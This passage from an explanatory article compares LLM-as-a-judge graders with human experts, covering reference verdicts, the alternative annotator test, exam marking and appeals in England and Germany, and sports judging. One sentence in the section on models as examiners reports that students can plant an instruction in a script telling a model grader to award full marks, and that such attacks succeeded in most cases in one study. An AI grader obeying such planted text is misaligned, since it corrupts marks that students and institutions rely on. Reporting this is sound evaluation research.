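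The correction fails if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose another model's answers are also 70% good, but their style leads the judge to pass half of the bad ones. The judge then passes 78% of that model's answers, and the same formula estimates that 80% are good. Avoiding this error requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, using answers whose quality is already known.

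## What to check a grader against when experts disagree

When experts disagree about an answer, someone has to choose which verdict to count as correct before checking a judge against it. The choice of this reference verdict can make the same judge look better or worse than a person.

### Five possible references

The easiest reference to get is one expert's verdict, and it is a good choice if that expert has the authority to set the standard. Nagl explains that under German examination law, each examiner sets their own standards for a task and must apply them equally to every script, so a model that assists an examiner should follow that examiner's standards. One expert's verdict is a weaker reference for questions whose answer doesn't depend on the expert, such as whether a reply describes a drug's risks correctly.

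Relying on a majority vote means assuming that there is one right verdict, that each expert is more likely than not to find it, and that the experts don't all make the same mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if a reply contains a subtle error that each expert has only a 40% chance of noticing, the majority notices it just 35% of the time.

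Researchers often use the mean of the experts' scores, assuming that errors in opposite directions cancel out. But the mean can be a score that nobody would defend. Suppose two examiners read an unclear instruction one way and each give an essay 8 out of 10, while a third reads it another way and gives it 2. The mean is 6, which is wrong on both readings.

Experts can also discuss an answer until they agree. Exam boards do something similar when senior examiners set a definitive mark for a sample answer. Discussion has an advantage over voting because one expert may point out a sentence that the others missed. But relying on the agreed verdict assumes that people changed their minds for good reasons, not because a senior colleague insisted. The verdict doesn't show which happened, so it helps to record each expert's own verdict before the discussion.

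The best reference is a fact that doesn't depend on any grader, such as the result of a calculation, but it has to be about the quality the graders were judging. Whether the warfarin patient later had a bleed would be a poor reference for the chatbot's reply, because patients can ignore good advice or be lucky after bad advice.

### An unfair comparison

Suppose three people and a model give yes-or-no verdicts. Each of the four is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are equally good, but a researcher could publish any of these figures:

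| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 68.0% |
| The model with the majority of the three people | 73.8% |
| One person with the majority, including that person's own vote | 84.0% |

Two people agree in 68% of cases, when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). The majority is right more often than any one person, so the model agrees with it more often, in 73.8% of cases (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104). The model looks better than the people if a report compares this figure with the 68%, and worse if it uses the 84%.

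A fair comparison uses the same reference for the model and each person. For example, a researcher could report how often the model agrees with one person, which is 68% here, or recruit a fourth person and compare both the model and that person with the majority of the other three.

Experts disagreed when grading answers in Legal Research Bench, a 2026 benchmark on US law. Three attorneys and several model judges graded the answers against yes-or-no criteria that attorneys had written. According to Nagl, agreement between the judges and the attorneys' majority had a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, and agreement among the attorneys had a kappa of 0.64. Nagl notes that the two figures are not directly comparable.

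We can estimate how well a fourth attorney would have matched that majority if we assume that yes and no are equally common, that the attorneys are equally good, and that each has the same chance of a mistake on every item. A kappa of 0.64 then means that two attorneys agree on 82% of items, which implies that each attorney is right 90% of the time and the majority 97.2%. A fourth attorney would have a kappa of about 0.76 against the majority, so the judges did slightly worse than a fourth attorney would have.

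But the attorneys might always agree on 64% of the items and choose at random on the rest. Two attorneys would still agree on 82% of items, but the majority would be no easier to match than a single attorney, and the fourth attorney's kappa would be only 0.64. Unless the judges were lucky, their results rule out this extreme, because nobody can predict random choices. An attorney's kappa against the majority would therefore be somewhere between 0.64 and 0.76, and the judges could be better or worse than that. With 341 items, a difference of a few hundredths could also be chance.

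### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to treat the agreement between people as the most a judge can achieve. The majority labels that Lv and colleagues gave to pairs of research reports can illustrate why this is a mistake. Suppose that any two of three experts agree on 71.4% of the pairs. Each vote is either unanimous, in which case every expert matches the majority, or split two to one, in which case two of the three do. If A is the agreement between two experts, an expert matches the majority this often:

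(1 + A) / 2

For A = 71.4%, the result is about 86%. So a single expert exceeds the supposed ceiling, partly because the majority includes that expert's own vote.

A judge with no vote in the majority can also exceed the agreement rate between two people. In the example with three people who are each right 80% of the time, two people agree 68% of the time. A judge that is always right would agree with any one person 80% of the time and with the majority 89.6% of the time.

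In that example, a judge that matches the majority more than 89.6% of the time must repeat some of the majority's mistakes. A judge that always matched the majority would get a perfect score but misjudge roughly one output in ten.

Human agreement is still worth reporting. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people disagree with the majority label too, so it is hard to tell whether a judge's score is good without knowing what a person would score on the same task.

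### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison, in which the reference for both the model and a person is the verdicts of the other people. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 outputs that they have graded. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each output, work out what share of the remaining people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining people's scores.
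2. Count how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's result, because human grading costs more. The recommended margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a significance test to check whether the model's result is higher than the person's reduced result. If it is, the model beats that person.
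5. Do the same for each of the other people, and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose an expert and a model grade 100 outputs. The model is closer to the other experts on 15 outputs, the expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The model therefore did at least as well as the expert on 80 outputs, and the expert did at least as well as the model on 85. With a margin of 0.2, the model's 0.80 only has to beat 0.65 (0.85 minus 0.2), which it does (p is about 0.007). The model then counts as having beaten the expert, even though the expert was closer to the other experts more often.

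A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, which may be all a researcher needs. But the margin is largest for experts, and people usually hire experts when mistakes would be serious, so a hospital could reasonably insist on a margin of zero.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. But results could vary within a dataset. When grading photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

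Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for verdicts in categories, a judge gets the best possible result by always giving the majority verdict. If the person left out voted with the majority, she and the judge tie. If she didn't, more of the remaining people agree with the judge than with her, because leaving her out removes a vote for her verdict and none for the majority's. So a model that is right when most people are wrong does worse on this test than one that repeats their mistake.

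Omar and colleagues developed a version of the test for data where different people grade different outputs. They replace one randomly chosen human verdict on each output with the model's, and the model passes if Krippendorff's alpha falls by no more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The margin grows as people disagree more, and in simulations even a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

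### Six judges of German law

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used the alternative annotator test on 45 solutions to 15 German law cases. Each case had one solution from a person working alone, one from a person using AI, and one from a model. Five reviewers shared the grading, with three assigned to each solution, and they didn't know where the solutions came from. The test used a margin of 0.15.

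| Judge | Reviewers beaten, on human-written solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 | pass |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | pass |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | fail |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | fail |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | at most 1 of 5 | fail |
| Qwen3.5-397B | at most 1 of 5 | fail |

One reviewer made the difference between passing and failing for four of these judges. Each reviewer marked 7 to 21 of the solutions, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini beat runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so Nagl and colleagues describe the two passes as promising but not established.

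All six judges did worse on solutions written by models, and GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers on them. This matters because a benchmark judge mostly grades answers from models. The small sample may explain some of the drop, since there were only 15 of these solutions, or about nine per reviewer, and it is hard to get a significant result from nine. But GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers' mean was also lower for these solutions (0.64 compared with 0.76), and a small sample alone wouldn't be expected to lower a correlation.

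A separate comparison used the mark given by whoever wrote each case as the reference. Nagl and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for this comparison and called it stricter, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass.

They also argue that GPT-5.4-mini's deviations are within the range of human disagreement. On average, its scores were 10.8 points out of 100 from the mean of the three reviewers, while the highest and lowest reviewers were 23.9 points apart. This comparison is also unfair, because the gap between the highest and lowest of three scores is naturally larger than the distance from one score to a mean. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a fourth reviewer would have been about 13 points from the mean of the other three on average. GPT-5.4-mini was a little closer than that, so the conclusion still holds.

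### When more than one verdict is right

All these tests compare a judge with the verdicts people gave, but a person may think another verdict was equally defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the rating form allows only one answer, the experts have to pick one, and their choice may reflect habit more than judgement.

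Suppose experts grade 100 replies to the warfarin patient for urgency. For 80 replies the right verdict is clear. The other 20 say something like "try to see someone this week", and the experts think that either a pass or a fail would be reasonable. Because they have to choose, most of them give the reply the benefit of the doubt and pass it. Two judges then grade the same replies:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
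|---|---|---|
| Clear replies graded correctly | 72 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Borderline replies passed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agreement with the experts' single verdicts | 92% | 80% |
| Agreement if either verdict is acceptable on borderline replies | 92% | 100% |

Judge Y makes no mistakes, but Judge X looks better when both are checked against the experts' single verdicts. A hospital that relied on those verdicts would choose Judge X, which misgrades one in ten clear replies.

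Guerdan and colleagues found this can happen with real judges. The judge picked by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one picked by their own method. Nagl cites a loss of up to 31%, apparently from another version of the paper. The result depends on which answers the form allows, how researchers combine the answers, and how they measure agreement.

One solution is to let experts mark every verdict they could defend. But if an expert marks both options whenever a question is difficult, every judge will score well on those questions, whichever option it picks. Asking experts to give a reason for each verdict would discourage this.

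### Disagreement as information

Some researchers go further and want to keep everyone's verdicts instead of reducing them to one label. Omar and colleagues cite several papers that study disagreement itself, including *Truth is a lie* by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty (2015). A majority label looks the same whether the vote was close or unanimous, but a reply that four out of ten people call dangerous deserves another look.

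A majority can also hide differences between groups of people. Omar and colleagues tested this on DICES-350, a dataset in which people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed the test against the whole pool of people. When the researchers repeated it within each of 13 groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed in the Latinx group. Failing means that there wasn't enough evidence to justify replacing a person, so it doesn't prove that the models misjudge what Latinx people consider safe. The three failures also aren't separate findings, because all three models were compared with the same people's verdicts. But they are a good reason to collect more data from that group.

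One of the two main objections to keeping every verdict is that much disagreement is error. Calderon and colleagues list untrained or unsuitable graders and unclear guidelines among the causes of disagreement, alongside real differences of opinion. If three people approve the flawed proof about prime numbers and a fourth rejects it, recording a 75% approval rate treats the three mistaken approvals as valid opinions.

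The other, practical objection is that a hospital has to either send a reply or hold it back. Omar and colleagues make a similar point about research, where training or evaluating a model usually requires one target for each item. They therefore focus on what the graders have in common.

The votes are still worth keeping despite both objections. Researchers can publish them along with the label they used, and readers who need a single verdict can use the label. Asking the same people to grade some outputs again and explain their verdicts would help separate careless errors from faultless disagreements.

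### A minority reading of the Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 model judges with three examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. Each model judge received the question, the official model answer, the essay and the Bar Council's grading regulation. It had to place the essay in one of eight tiers, score it from 0 to 10 and write a paragraph justifying the grade.

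The examiners disagreed on a point the regulation did not cover. Nagl reports that 22 of the 26 judges gave scores that matched or nearly matched the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was also defensible. If each judge had copied an examiner at random, about nine would have chosen the minority reading.

This could mean that model judges tend to favour the more common opinion, but the 26 judges weren't independent. They had the same instructions and the same model answer, which may have pointed towards the majority reading. The study also doesn't show that the majority was right, since the regulation left the question open.

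If model judges replaced the examiners, the minority reading would disappear from the marks without anyone deciding to reject it. Graders would agree more often, which would appear as an improvement in a test that uses the majority as its reference. The Bar Council would be more transparent if it decided which reading applies, or accepted both, and wrote that into the regulation.

### How to recognize a grader better than the experts

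A test that treats the experts' majority as correct can't identify a grader that is better than the majority, but agreement with individual people can give a hint. If people are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a grader that is right with probability a agrees with any one person this often:

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

This gives an agreement rate with each person of 68% for a grader as accurate as the people, 74% for one that is right 90% of the time, and 80% for one that is always right. So a model that agrees with each person more often than people agree with each other may be more accurate than they are.

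Omar and colleagues found that replacing a human verdict with the model's raised agreement within the panel in 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed with the standard prompt. They take this as a sign that the model is a better choice than another person from the same pool. But a model that had learned people's typical mistakes would also raise agreement, and they acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that models and people share.

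An outside fact can rule this out. CIFAR-10H is a collection of small images labelled by many people. Each image also has an original label, which Omar and colleagues treated as correct. By that standard, the people were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but weaker evidence that it works for essays or medical advice.

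For open-ended outputs, researchers can extend the planted-error test to other changes that should have a known effect on an answer's score. For legal answers, Nagl suggests paraphrasing without changing the legal content, which should leave the score unchanged, adding padding, which shouldn't raise it, and removing a decisive reason, which should lower it. If experts and a model grade the same variants, we can see which of them handles these changes better.

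Researchers can also ask new experts to review the outputs on which the model and the original experts disagree. The new experts would see both verdicts and the reasons for them, in random order and without being told which came from the model. They would then check the reasons against the output, a calculation or a published source. Nagl describes a broadly similar review of American law exams, which looked at the largest differences between a professor's grades and a model's and found errors by both.

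The new experts might be impressed by a fluent explanation, so a reason should count only if they can verify it. Verifying a reason can be much easier than finding it. If a model rejects the proof that three experts approved and names n = 40 as the exception, the new experts only need to multiply 41 by 41. They should also check some outputs on which the model and the original experts agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

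## How examinations set and correct marks

Students in England take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Four exam boards mark the papers, and Ofqual, the regulator, sets the rules. Examiners have three months to mark around 15 million scripts, according to Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). So the boards have to get a great many examiners to apply the same standard, and notice quickly when one doesn't.

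### From mark scheme to final mark

Most marking now happens on screen. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, and Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2018), in *Marking consistency metrics*, add some of the details:

1. The board gives examiners a mark scheme, a rubric that explains how to award the marks, and trains them to use it.
2. Each examiner marks a sample of real answers and may start only if the marks meet the required standard.
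3. Senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree on a mark for each. This is the definitive mark, and the pre-marked answers are called seeds.
4. The software mixes the seeds into each examiner's work, where they typically make up about 5% of the answers. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds.
5. If the examiner's mark is within a permitted distance of the definitive mark, called the tolerance, the examiner carries on. If not, the board may give guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking.
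6. The board may also check what that examiner marked earlier and correct it.

The examiner's mark for a seed never counts towards a result, because the student receives the definitive mark.

Seeds are better at catching frequent marking errors than rare ones. An examiner who marks 1,000 answers will see about 50 seeds. If she gets one answer in ten badly wrong, the chance that no seed reveals it is about 0.5%, but that chance rises to about 60% if she gets one in a hundred badly wrong.

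For long answers, some boards also have two examiners mark a random sample without seeing each other's marks. Under one system, the student gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. Under the other, the second examiner is always a senior one, and the student gets that examiner's mark. The first system slightly inflates marks. If both examiners are unbiased and their marks typically vary by one mark, the higher of the two will be about half a mark too high on average.

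Most boards also split up scripts so that different people mark different questions and a harsh examiner affects only part of a student's total. In simulations from *Marking consistency studies*, by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, differences in total marks were only about 10% larger when one person marked the whole script.

All this depends on the definitive marks being sound. Rhead and colleagues point out that boards keep no formal record of how senior examiners decided each one. If most examiners agree on a different mark for a seed, the definitive mark may be wrong. A board could also make its marking look more consistent than it is by choosing seeds that are easy to mark.

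### How often students get the definitive grade

Rhead and colleagues used records from summer 2017 to estimate how often students receive the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. The data covered 453 components, such as single exam papers, and 16.4 million marking events, nearly all of them from seeds. Only 86 qualifications in 14 subjects had complete data, so the results for final grades cover only those qualifications.

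For each question, the researchers calculated how far examiners' marks were from the definitive mark on average, and how widely the marks varied. They added up these figures to estimate the variation in a student's total, then used a normal distribution to work out how often that variation would move the total across a grade boundary.

A student's chance of getting the right grade depends on the width of the grades as well as on the examiners. Suppose a grade covers ten marks, and examiners' totals vary around the definitive total with a standard deviation of four marks. A student whose definitive total is in the middle of the grade has a 79% chance of getting that grade, while a student right on a boundary has about a 50% chance. If students are spread evenly across the grade, the average chance is 68%. If the grade covered only five marks, the average would be 44% with the same marking.

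The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

The gap between subjects exists mainly because English has more essay questions. There is little sign that English examiners are worse than those elsewhere. Published studies from around the world found that examiners gave exactly the same mark on six-mark questions 46% to 75% of the time. Agreement in the seven English subjects that Rhead and colleagues checked was mostly within that range and hardly changed between 2013 and 2017.

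Seeds might not be typical answers, so Holmes and colleagues checked the method by having up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts in each of 23 exam units. Marks varied slightly more than in the seed data, but the units with the most variation were largely the same. The researchers excluded examiners whose marking the principal examiner rated as problematic, which reduced the variation. They excluded 14 of the 59 examiners recruited for English literature and none of the 24 for mathematics. The study's examiners marked eight months after the real exam and without seeds, so the share of problematic examiners in live marking may well be lower.

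### Is one grade in four wrong?

Dennis Sherwood, an independent consultant, counts a grade as wrong if it differs from the definitive one. TeachingTimes' *Assessment Policy* gives these figures for every 100 students:

| Subject | Definitive grade | Grade too low | Grade too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Economics | 74 | 13 | 13 |
| History | 56 | 22 | 22 |

Ofqual didn't publish an average across subjects, so Sherwood calculated one, weighting each subject by its number of students. On average, about 75 grades in 100 are right and 25 are wrong. The 14 subjects account for over 60% of grades, and HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* calculates that even if all other subjects were as consistent as mathematics, about 18% of grades would still be wrong in this sense.

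In *How reliable are exam grades?*, Curnock Cook calls the one-in-four claim wrong. Ofqual argues that the definitive mark is often only one of several equally correct marks. If an essay is on the borderline between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", some examiners may give it 7 and others 8, and it would be hard to call either mark an error.

Ofqual is right to object to calling these grades "wrong". The data measure how often a student's grade differs from the one based on the senior examiners' marks, and a grade that differs can still reflect a reasonable judgement. The TeachingTimes article says that the grades it calls wrong come from legitimate marks. Some of the differences may be mistakes, but nobody can tell how many, because the boards record only one acceptable mark for each seed. The boards could find out by asking senior examiners to record every mark they would accept.

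Ofqual's reply also doesn't much help a student who misses a university place because her essay got the 7. Both marks may be legitimate, but her grade still depended on who marked her work. Comparing grades with the definitive one may even understate this dependence. In the ten-mark example, an ordinary examiner's grade matches the definitive grade 68% of the time, but two ordinary examiners would give the same grade only about 57% of the time if their departures from the definitive mark are independent.

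Glenys Stacey, then Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in a much-quoted phrase that grades are "reliable to one grade either way". Wonkhe published the objection that a student with ABB might then deserve anything from A*AA to BCC, but the ends of that range are very unlikely. If each grade has a 13% chance of being too low, as in economics, all three will be too low for about one student in 450.

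One remedy would be to report a score with a margin, such as 173 ± 4, instead of a grade. Ofqual considered this in 2013, but 84% of respondents to its consultation preferred to keep grades. Universities would probably have set their own cut-offs on the new scale anyway.

### When a review may change a mark

A school that suspects a mistake can ask the exam board for a review, with the student's consent. The reviewer looks for marking errors in each task, as Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) explains. If the reviewer finds an error, the board must correct the mark, whether that raises or lowers it.

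The definition of a marking error is therefore the nearest thing English exams have to a line between error and opinion. Ofqual's *GCSE (9 to 1) Qualification Level Conditions and Requirements* defines it as "a mark which could not reasonably have been awarded", given the student's work, the marking criteria and the board's procedures. The definition names three examples:

- an administrative error, such as leaving a task unmarked or adding up the marks incorrectly;
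- a failure to apply the criteria or procedures that involved no academic judgement;
- "an unreasonable exercise of academic judgment".

Ofqual's *GCE Guidance on considering Marking Errors on a review or appeal* gives the same definition for A levels. Ofqual's *Guidance on considering marking errors on a review or appeal* (2016) tells reviewers to decide first whether a task has only right and wrong marks or calls for academic judgement. If it has only right and wrong marks, they correct any wrong mark. If it calls for judgement, a reviewer who would have given a different mark has to ask whether the original was reasonable. The 2019 article says boards "should not change one legitimate mark for another legitimate mark".

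Suppose any mark from 6 to 8 is reasonable for an essay, and the reviewer would have given it 8. If the first examiner gave it 6, the mark stays at 6 because it is reasonable. If she gave it 4, she made a marking error, and the reviewer might raise the mark to 8. So a student whose essay was mismarked can end up two marks ahead of a student whose equally good essay was marked strictly.

Letting reviewers replace any mark with the one they preferred would also be unfair. A review would give students a second chance at a higher mark, and students whose schools didn't request one would miss out.

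A school that is still dissatisfied can appeal to the exam board. After that, it can apply to Ofqual, which checks only whether the board followed its procedures and doesn't re-mark the work, according to Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026).

### What the review figures show

By Sherwood's account in *Exam marking consistency*, Ofqual has published the subject-by-subject probabilities of receiving the definitive grade only once, in 2018. In a letter to an MP, Ofqual (2025) said its research confirms that marking is "generally good" and comparable with marking in other countries, but gave no new figures. Ofqual does publish annual statistics on reviews. Those for summer 2025 come from Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025):

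| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
| Grades challenged | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Grades changed | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Reviewed marks left unchanged | 62.7% | 55.7% |

Jo Saxton, then chief regulator, told MPs in 2022 that the small number of grades changed on review was key evidence that grades are right. Sherwood (2022) disputes this in *HEPI Christmas Quiz*. The argument is weak because most grades never go to review, and reviewers must leave a reasonable mark alone even if they would have given another. We would therefore expect few changes even if many grades depended on which reasonable examiner marked the student's work.

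Sherwood notes that, in the same statistics, 38.8% of reviews in 2025 found and corrected an error, and he asks how many errors there are in the 97.1% of marks that nobody reviewed. Errors are probably less common in those marks, because schools choose which marks to challenge. They can see the marked GCSE scripts before they decide, and they pay a fee if the grade stays the same. Of the GCSE marks that changed, 69.7% went up, which suggests that schools were fairly good at finding harshly marked scripts.

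Schools also choose students who are just short of a higher grade when they request reviews. About 11% of reviewed GCSE marks went down, but only about 230 of the 243,150 challenged grades did, presumably because most of these students were well above the minimum mark for their grade.

The share of marks changed on review also varies with little relation to how consistent the marking is. Among the GCSE papers that schools challenged most often, reviewers changed 76% of the marks on one economics paper but 11% on one history paper, although economics was the more consistent subject in Ofqual's 2018 study. Reviewers of history essays may find fewer marks they can call unreasonable.

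How strictly the boards apply the rule also matters. In 2017, the number of GCSE grades changed on review rose by 52%. Ofqual's chief regulator at the time told MPs that the original marking hadn't caused the rise and that some boards hadn't followed the rules for reviews (Whittaker, *52% hike in GCSE grade changes*).

### Defensible answers in German law

In German law, by contrast, examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. This is Nagl's summary of two Federal Constitutional Court decisions of 17 April 1991, one on court review of examinations (BVerfGE 84, 34) and one on multiple-choice papers (BVerfGE 84, 59). The candidate's freedom to give such an answer is called the *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. It has constitutional force because exams that control access to a profession restrict people's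 freedom to choose their occupation.

The rule protects a candidate's defensible conclusion but doesn't entitle her to a particular mark. Suppose legal scholars disagree about whether a certain contract is valid, and a candidate defends the minority view. If her examiner marks that view wrong, a court can fully review whether it is defensible. But if the examiner accepts it and gives her 9 points out of 18 because her argument is thin, she can't ask the court for 11. The examiner judges how persuasive and well structured the argument is, and the court checks only whether the examiner read the whole script correctly, applied the same standards to everyone, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations.

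A related rule is that examiners should not deduct points for follow-on errors. For example, a candidate who wrongly decides that a contract was never concluded will go on to say that no payment is due. The second statement is wrong only because of the first, so deducting points for both would punish one mistake twice. The examiner should judge the later step against the candidate's own earlier decision and deduct points only for any new mistake in it.

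The English rule protects a reasonable mark and the German rule protects a reasonable answer, a difference that matters most when the mark scheme itself is at fault. If a scheme leaves out a defensible answer, an English examiner who follows it seems to have made no marking error, because the definition of a marking error takes the criteria as given. Under German law, the candidate can still object that her answer was defensible. A model judge with a fixed list of criteria has the same weakness as the faulty scheme. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested with alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

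### Models as examiners

In England, a model may not decide a student's marks on its own. Ofqual told exam boards this in September 2023, as Tes' *Exams* reports, and Ofqual (2026) repeated it in January 2026. The rules require a human judgement, and Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes their definition of an assessor as "a person". Ofqual also gives bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency as reasons. Its working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, also from January 2026, leaves other uses open for discussion. One exam board, AQA, had earlier announced a trial of AI as a check on human marking.

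Appeals are a further obstacle to AI marking. Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark, and that the present appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A reviewer can ask whether a human examiner exercised academic judgement reasonably, but it's unclear what that question would mean for an AI score that might change if the same answer were marked again.

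Most of what we know about models marking real exams comes from studies that have them re-mark scripts people have already graded. The results depend heavily on what the model receives. A rubric usually helps, and Nagl describes a German study in which open models with neither a rubric nor a sample solution gave grades almost unrelated to the human ones. Some of the tests are also very small. One study of the Brazilian bar exam checked its judge on three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed, so it couldn't show whether the judge would recognize a failing one.

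Splitting the marking between models and people saves less time than we might hope. In one calculus exam, people had to mark about 70% of the answers for the combined marking to be as accurate as human marking. Students can also manipulate a model, unlike a human examiner, by writing an instruction in the script to award full marks. In a study of rubric-based model graders, such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. Even with a rubric, a model can miss a fundamental error, as one did in the Polish study.

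Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using models to give feedback on practice exams and to assist examiners. No study has validated a model that grades law exams for credit without an examiner.

Several laws in Germany and the EU point the same way:

- German examination law requires the examiner to read and evaluate every script personally.
- The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that is based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance with explicit consent.
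- The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and show that the systems are accurate and hard to manipulate. Universities that use them will have to put competent people in charge and inform candidates. Legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

An examiner who accepts every grade a model proposes takes a legal risk, because adding a human signature may not be enough to satisfy the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to make a decision. Seeing the model's grade first may also sway the examiner, so Nagl suggests that she form her own view before looking at it.

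### What graders of AI outputs have borrowed

Graders of AI outputs already use rubrics and panels of judges, which correspond to mark schemes and double marking. Some developers also compare a judge's grades with those of experts before relying on it, as OpenAI did for HealthBench. Examiners must pass a similar test before they start marking, but in AI grading the test is optional and most researchers skip it.

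The later steps are much less common. An exam board keeps testing its examiners while they work, with a tolerance fixed in advance and consequences for anyone who exceeds it. A developer could do the same by mixing expert-graded answers into everything the judge grades. Nagl proposes a similar system for law exams, with test answers, repeated runs, recalibration whenever the model changes and a record of every rubric version. Nagl describes this combination as new.

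Hidden answers would have a slightly different purpose for a model judge. A fixed version of a model doesn't get tired or careless halfway through a pile of scripts, as an examiner can, but its provider may replace it with a harsher version. A judge that experts tested on last year's models may also misjudge the longer or more polished answers of this year's, so the expert-graded answers need to come from the models now under test.

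Exam boards rely on students and schools to look for mistakes in marks, a practice that carries over badly to AI outputs. A language model has no stake in its grade, and a patient who reads a chatbot's reply usually won't know that anyone graded it. The developer of a low-ranked model has a reason to complain, but only about harsh verdicts. Exam reviews also tend to miss generous marks, since few students ask for a review of a mark that is too high. In medicine, a generous verdict on a dangerous reply is a worse mistake than a harsh verdict, so a hospital would have to check a random sample of passed replies itself.

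Graders of AI outputs can repeat work that an exam board can't. If a rubric turns out to be faulty, a developer can correct it and have the judge grade every answer again. The developer can also ask the model the same question fifty times to see how much its answers vary, while a student sits each paper only once. A benchmark can tolerate some random error in single verdicts because it averages over many of them. Students have no such average to offset an unlucky mark, so exams need reviews and appeals even when the marking is good overall.

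## How judged sports arrive at a score

A gymnastics routine, like an essay, has no answer key. The panel usually has to score it before the next gymnast starts, while an exam board has three months to settle its marks. Gymnastics and figure skating both deal with this by having some officials identify what the athlete did and others judge how well she did it.

### Separate panels for what and how well

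The International Gymnastics Federation, or FIG, publishes Codes of Points that give each skill a value and each fault a deduction. The difficulty score (D) starts at zero and rises with the value of the skills in the routine. The execution score (E) starts at 10 and falls with each fault, such as bent knees or a step on landing. The final score is D plus E, minus any penalties, such as the one for stepping outside the floor area.

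*Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent* (Bučar Pajek, Čuk and colleagues, 2013) describes the panels under the 2009 Code. Two judges submitted a joint difficulty (D) score, so nobody could calculate afterwards how closely they had agreed. At the biggest competitions, six other judges each gave an execution (E) score. The highest and lowest were dropped and the middle four averaged, which is called a trimmed mean.

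In figure skating, a technical panel uses video replay to help identify each jump, spin and step sequence, which determines the element's base value. The judges then mark its quality. *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) describes the system at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Nine judges marked up to 13 elements per routine from −5 to +5, then gave five marks of up to 10 for broader qualities such as skating skills and interpretation. Here too, the final marks were trimmed means.

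The division between the technical panel and the execution judges doesn't separate fact from opinion perfectly. The technical panel decides whether a jump was fully rotated, which can be a close call, and execution judges have to notice facts such as a bent knee. But a judge who loves a skater's style can't credit a double jump as a triple.

### What trimming does to biased marks

Suppose a gymnast has a D score of 5.6, and five execution judges give her 8.2, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6. The middle three average 8.4, so she scores 14.0. If she stepped outside the floor area once, a penalty of 0.1 brings her down to 13.9.

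Suppose the judge who gave 8.2 wants her to win and gives a much higher mark instead. In the last two rows of the table, the judge who gave 8.3 does the same.

| Execution marks | Trimmed mean | Plain mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6 | 8.40 | 8.40 | 8.4 |
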